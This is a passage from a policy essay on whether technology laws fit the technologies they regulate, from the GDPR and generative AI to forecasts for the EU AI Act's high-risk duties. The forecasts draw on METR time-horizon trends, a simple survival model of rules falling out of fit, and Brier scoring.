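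No law in the table went from a miss to a fit within five years because of delegated power, the remedy that reformers recommend most. Presidents kept raising the computer threshold, but Congress had set the unit it was measured in. Courts repeatedly rejected the FCC's rewritten leasing list. The EU closed the gap in its money-laundering rules with new legislation instead. Delegated power helped later, when the FCC dropped leasing duties that no longer served a purpose. It also works only if officials use it, and by September 2026 the European Commission had not raised its compute threshold.

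Gervais (2010) argues in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* that regulation is more likely to fail the less developed a technology is, because such technologies evolve unpredictably and lead to others. This fits the three forecasting failures, which all concerned products that had barely reached the public. But the web was also very undeveloped in 1996, and section 230 has lasted. Gervais could reply that section 230 mostly limits liability and sets no technical requirements, which is close to the restraint he recommends.

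### Whether broad principles last

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a test of the claim that broad principles outlast detailed rules. It began to apply in May 2018, and its main principles name no technology. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) calls it obsolete, arguing that generative AI strains three of its principles. The GDPR is not in the table, because adding a law on the strength of such a claim would make the selection problem worse.

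EU data protection law requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis. An AI developer cannot ask millions of people for consent to use text about them from the web. The main alternative is "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the company's aims against people's rights. In 2023 the EU's highest court refused to let Meta rely on it for targeted advertising. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest if they had a legitimate aim, they could not achieve it with less personal data, and people's rights did not outweigh it.

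The second principle is accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that the GDPR assumes people can find an error and correct it, but a chatbot can produce a new falsehood each time it answers. One man complained that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that the only effective fix was to block all personal information about him, and that this would restrict access to information about a public figure.

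The third is erasure. Developers have no reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model without retraining it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a trained model contains no personal data. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board said that some models do, and that regulators must decide case by case.

G'sell's evidence only partly supports her conclusion that laws built on broad principles can quickly become obsolete or impracticable. The GDPR, one such law, applied to ChatGPT years before the AI Act did. *Generative AI and data protection* recounts that Italy's regulator temporarily banned the service and later found that OpenAI had broken the law.

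A rule can also serve its purpose even when a new technology makes it hard to follow. ChatGPT allegedly told a user in Norway that he had murdered two of his children, which is the kind of harm an accuracy rule should prevent. The rule requires only "every reasonable step", which leaves regulators some discretion.

The erasure problem is more serious, because the GDPR assumes, as the American copyright safe harbours do, that the material is stored somewhere it can be deleted from. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, calls this a structural mismatch. It recommends that developers deal with erasure when they design a model instead of afterwards.

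On the five-way test, the GDPR gets (e) for May 2018 and (d) for May 2023. The broadest laws in the table also avoided (a), (b) and (c), but courts spent 20 years resolving a question about one of them. Broad wording seems to replace misses with uncertainty, which is usually an improvement, although it can lead to legal costs.

### General law, special law or waiting

Dickinson, who would leave new technologies to general law, cites a trade-off described by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. A precise rule takes more work to write because officials must settle its content in advance, while a general standard takes more work to apply because someone must settle its content later. Montana used a standard for speeding from 1995 to 1998, when it required drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. Dickinson thinks standards suit fast-changing technology better because a judge decides after seeing the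 facts.

His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. It punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to certain computers, and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer on the internet. Employees who broke company policy by checking personal email were then arguably criminals. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

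The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is an odd example for an argument in favour of general laws, because it named no particular technique and its trouble came from how much it covered. Courts took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to narrow it. Section 230 is a harder case for Dickinson's argument, because general libel law had discouraged online forums from moderating. Higher courts might have corrected this in time, but Congress did so within a year by passing a special law that still applies.

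Chander treats the choice between regulating early and waiting as a question about particular risks. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2016 how to handle internet-connected household devices, privacy advocates wanted legal requirements, and IBM answered "Wait and see". He describes three ways of writing law for a technology that will change:

- Legislators can describe what a product does. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that China's promise to open its market for film and music distribution covered downloads as well as discs, because the wording was generic.
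- They can leave the decision to judges afterwards, as American copyright law does with fair use, which permits some copying without permission.
- They can try to include the future in advance. A children's privacy law defines the internet by its current protocol "or any predecessor or successor protocols".

Writing a law in technology-neutral terms, or defining a technology by its function, does not reliably prevent these problems. Dickinson notes that Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act without favouring any technology, but home video recorders and streaming still produced disputes nobody had foreseen. California's rules on self-driving cars defined them by function, as vehicles that could drive without a human controlling or monitoring them. Tesla argued that its Autopilot fell outside the rules because it needed a driver's attention, and Chander thinks the text supports Tesla.

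Because of such failures, Bennett Moses thinks reformers should aim for a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly as they change, instead of expecting any single statute to stay neutral between them. Agencies, courts and law-reform bodies would each do part of the work. The table gives her view some support, since a court repaired the British embryo law, and prosecutors and internet providers did much to repair the American email law.

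### Whether law only follows

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, objects to the question itself because she thinks the story of law lagging behind technology hides how far law shapes technology from the start. In *Governing innovation*, she recalls asking law students in 2009 whether they would ever say no to an innovation. The question stunned them, although new financial products had just helped cause a recession. In *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she and two colleagues write that science and technology "govern lives as surely as law does".

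Anh Nguyen makes a similar argument in a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney. Patents, export controls and government purchasing already determine who can build quantum technologies, before there is a market to regulate. On this view, people who complain that law comes too early or too late overlook most of what it does.

The laws in the table affect which technologies people sell, use and build. The threat of lawsuits kept digital tape out of American shops for years, and the British licensing system pushes scientists towards embryo models. Engineers who want to sell delivery robots in Wisconsin will try to keep them under 80 pounds.

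This also shows a weakness in the five-way test, which treats the technology as unaffected by the law. A law can be rated (e) because companies redesigned their products to suit it, or because a ban kept a practice rare. Some laws in the table may therefore fit more because they shaped the technology or its use than because their drafters predicted it well.

Legislators cannot influence how every technology covered by their laws develops. The British Parliament did not influence how scientists cloned a sheep near Edinburgh, and the EU did not decide how CRISPR would work, but each had a law that had to apply to the result.

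## Forecasting whether AI rules will fit

About four in ten of the older laws missed, but with only ten laws the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Forecasting a 40% chance of a miss for every new AI rule would also ignore most of what the forecaster knows about each one. It is better to estimate separately when the rule will apply, what systems people will be using by then, and whether the text will cover those systems, because a forecaster may know a lot about the date but almost nothing about the systems.

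### When will the rule apply?

Of the AI rules described so far, 13 have reached their first scheduled application date, and ten of them began to apply that day. The exceptions were the American rule on chip exports, Colorado's first Act, and the EU's high-risk duties for the listed areas. A forecaster who knew nothing else could start with about a 77% chance that an AI rule will apply on its first scheduled date.

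But the rules that run late are fairly predictable. Three of the 13 deal with AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Only South Korea's began on time, and it began without fines. Nine of the other ten began on time. The hiring and lending laws are therefore a better guide to the EU's high-risk duties, now due in December 2027, than the average for all 13.

A rule can also start on time for only some companies. The EU's transparency rules began in August 2026, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, certain providers whose image or text generators were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

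Legislators who have moved a law's start date may move it again. Colorado moved its date again before the second one arrived, and the EU postponed its law against importing goods from deforested land in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Two cases remembered because they slipped twice can't show how often this happens, but they are a reason not to treat a new date as certain. The EU may also revise its AI rules again after the 2026 amendment, which Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, describes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* as the first major revision to how the EU is implementing the AI Act.

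Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people post probabilities and the site later scores them, are most useful for questions about dates, because anyone can check the answer in an official record. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. If a platform had asked in June 2024 whether Colorado's AI Act would apply on 1 February 2026, the answer would have been no. If it had asked whether Colorado would have a law on AI in hiring in force by the end of January 2027, the answer would probably be yes. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that the state had given up. Neither result would show whether the law fit the technology it regulates.

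### What systems will people be using?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

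METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 on METR's updated set of tasks, with a 95% interval of 162–223. For the period since 2023 alone, the doubling time falls to 131 days, and the interval runs from 107 to 161. Dividing the time between a law's proposal and its application by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the total growth.

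| Proposal to application | Doublings at 196 days | Growth | Doublings at 131 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 3.6 times | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| 6 years | 11.2 | 2,300 times | 16.7 | 108,000 times |

China's measures on generative AI took four months to go from draft to taking effect, which is less than one doubling period, so the technology had little time to move away from the draft. The EU's high-risk duties will have taken more than six years. Applying the faster doubling rate to that whole period would overstate the change, because the rate has held only since 2023 and the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

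Even so, the six-year row is too uncertain to take literally. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

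The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

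#### Faster progress at Anthropic

The trend may also be speeding up. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

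The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate concerns one company and a different index, so a forecaster cannot simply halve the 131 days. Halving them as an upper case would double every count in the faster columns, to about 33 doublings in six years.

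#### Where the forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree widely, and they have erred in both directions. In early 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A METR researcher had forecast 24 hours, but within weeks that looked too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work with AI. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

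Both accounts can be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and real work is messier. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it. Performance in real work matters more for a law, since the five-way test applies to the systems people use.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the fitted line to find when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month or year (2,000 hours), and labels the result an extrapolation, not a forecast. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes seven doublings, or two and a half years at the faster pace and nearly four at the slower one.

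Laws have mostly stopped fitting when the technology changed in kind, as when people started keeping their email on a company's server, so a forecaster should not convert doublings directly into a chance that the law will miss. Chatbots improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, yet a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine still fitted them. For hiring, the forecast depends mainly on whether employers in December 2027 will buy software made for sorting applicants or give the whole job to a general-purpose agent. At the current pace the horizon will grow by a factor of 3.6 to 6.9 by then, so companies will very likely be selling agents that can write an advertisement, search for candidates, rank them and arrange interviews. It is much less certain how many employers will trust agents with the whole job.

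### Will the text cover those systems?

A simple model helps to show how much the passage of time could matter. Suppose that a rule fits when officials propose it, and that in each year it has the same small risk of ceasing to fit. Call that risk the misfit rate, λ. If T is the time in years from proposal to application, divide T into n short slices. The rule survives each slice with probability 1 − λT/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

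chance of fit = e^(−λT)

| Proposal to application | λ = 10% a year | λ = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 97% | 94% |
| 1 year | 90% | 82% |
| 4.3 years (EU general-purpose models) | 65% | 42% |
| 6.6 years (EU high-risk duties, listed areas) | 52% | 27% |

These rates are illustrations, but the record gives a rough idea of their size. The ten older laws spent a combined total of about 20 years between proposal and application. Technology or its market clearly overtook two of them, a rate of about 10% a year (2/20). Counting all four misses raises the rate to about 20% a year.

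Two events are very little evidence. The standard 95% interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, which gives a misfit rate of 1% to 36% a year. Over 6.6 years, the chance of fit could be as low as 9% or as high as 92%.

A more basic reason to doubt the model is that the older laws that missed had not taken longer than those that fitted. This is partly because some laws, such as the one on open video systems, are wrong from the start. A better formula is (1 − q) × e^(−λT), where q is the chance that the proposal rests on a bad forecast. Bad forecasts account for about two of the four misses among the ten older laws, so q is about 20%. With λ at 10%, the chance of fit is about 72% after one year and 41% after 6.6 years.

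Legislators can also reduce the risk that a rule will be outdated by revising it before it takes effect, but only if they fix the part that is at risk. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models formally took 4.3 years and still fit when it began to apply. But negotiators had agreed on its text in December 2023, only 20 months before that date, and the forecasting model estimates an 85% chance that a rule still fits after 20 months at the lower rate. The EU's 2026 amendment did not fix the part at risk for agents, because it kept the test based on the provider's intended purpose.

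#### Why the rate need not be constant

The misfit rate, λ, could rise as the technology advances faster. If λ was 10% a year until October 2025 and has been 20% since, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, the EU's duties for high-risk AI have a 42% chance of fitting in December 2027, compared with 52% if λ had stayed at 10%.

Whether a higher rate of progress would last depends on why progress sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores. The jump would be temporary if the company had only caught up with its rivals, or if it had spent unusually heavily on one round of training and could not keep doing so. The acceleration could continue if models are learning general skills that help with every kind of task, or if AI is making researchers much more productive. Todd doubts this last explanation,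 but METR now attributes most of the acceleration to it.

Growth in time horizons could also slow if companies can no longer afford much larger training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46% of that growth comes from better algorithms and the other 54% from more computing power.

The model also has no way for a law to recover, although some do. Let μ be the yearly chance that someone repairs a rule that no longer fits. The chance of fit is then

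μ/(λ+μ) + λ/(λ+μ) × e^(−(λ+μ)T)

If rules stop fitting at a rate of 20% a year (λ) and are repaired at the same rate (μ), a rule has a 54% chance of fitting after 6.6 years, compared with 27% without repair. So a forecaster should put as much effort into studying who can amend a rule, and how quickly, as into studying the technology.

### Are older laws a fair comparison?

The best argument against using older laws to forecast whether AI rules will fit is that AI changes faster than tape recorders or telephone networks did. Its time horizon doubles every 131 days, which leaves legislators much less time to catch up. But companies and public authorities often keep software for many years. In 2026 an ordinary program for sorting applications still resembled the one that the EU's drafters had in mind in 2021. Older laws are therefore a better guide to rules about how employers and banks use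 AI than to rules about the most advanced models, where a new system can replace the old one within months.

Modern AI laws also give regulators more power to update them, which should lower the misfit rate or at least make misfits more likely to be fixed. But this only helps if officials use that power. *Regulating for the future*, a chapter from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that regulators have often had a "regulate-and-forget mindset" and that member countries lag in evaluating rules after passing them. The OECD also looked at 14 proposals for AI rules and found that many provide for such evaluation, though governments may not carry it out.

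Before publishing a law, officials could use AI to test its definitions against every product on the market or to search for ways around them. That would probably have caught some of the narrower mistakes, such as a threshold that ordinary computers were about to pass. It would have helped less with the longest delays, because a faster first draft does not settle disputes. Colorado's legislators disagreed about liability, and the European standards bodies have to get national experts to agree. Companies can also use AI to look for loopholes, so it is unclear whether AI-assisted drafting would make laws last longer.

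On balance, the older laws are a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether AI rules on hiring and lending will fit, but a poor one for rules on the newest models. For those, a forecaster should rely more on the few AI rules that have already begun to apply, most of which fitted.

### Two questions about December 2027

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it was right. The standard way to score one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

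**Will the EU's high-risk duties for the listed areas begin to apply on 2 December 2027?** The answer is yes unless a law published in the EU's Official Journal before that day has postponed or repealed providers' duties in any listed area. A promise not to impose fines for a while does not count as a delay.

A reasonable range is 60–80%, starting from the 77% of AI rules that started on time. The poor record of laws on hiring and lending and the missing standards lower the forecast. Legislators' choice of a fixed date in 2026 over a flexible one raises it, because reopening that date within 18 months would be embarrassing.

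The last postponement took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so another that took as long would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027. If the Commission has proposed nothing by then, the forecast should rise, but not to certainty, because the EU's second delay to the deforestation law took only about two months. If most of the standards are still missing in the summer, the forecast should fall again.

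**If the duties apply on that day, will they fit general-purpose agents that employers use to rank job applicants?** Three lawyers who specialise in EU technology law, chosen in advance, separately apply the five-way test to the law, the Commission's guidelines and any judgments as they stood on 2 December 2027. The answer is yes if at least two choose (e), "it fitted".

An estimate of 20–40% seems right here. Today the answer would be (d), because it is unsettled whether the agent's maker or the employer has the provider's duties. The Commission's final guidelines could settle this, but they would not bind a court, and a court is unlikely to have ruled by then. Even a clear answer might leave a small firm responsible for documenting a system it cannot inspect, which some lawyers would not call a fit. The estimate overlaps with the 27–52% that the survival model gives for 6.6 years, but mostly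 by coincidence, because it is based on a particular unsettled clause and not on the passage of time.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster considers agents. Suppose there is an 80% chance that most employers who use AI to select applicants will still rely on products made for hiring, including those that contain a large language model, and perhaps a 95% chance that the rules fit such products. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that general-purpose agents will have become the main tool, and a 30% chance that the rules fit those. The chance that the rules fit the main system is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82%.

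Multiplying the midpoints of the two ranges, 70% and 30%, gives a 21% chance that the duties will start on time and fit agents. The remaining 79% includes the chance that the duties will start late but fit, because another postponement would give legislators time to fix the text.

Two results are too few to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. Colorado's new Act and New York's RAISE Act are due to apply on 1 January 2027, and the American stablecoin law on 18 January. Anyone who writes the same two questions for these three laws now will know the answers to the date questions within seven weeks.
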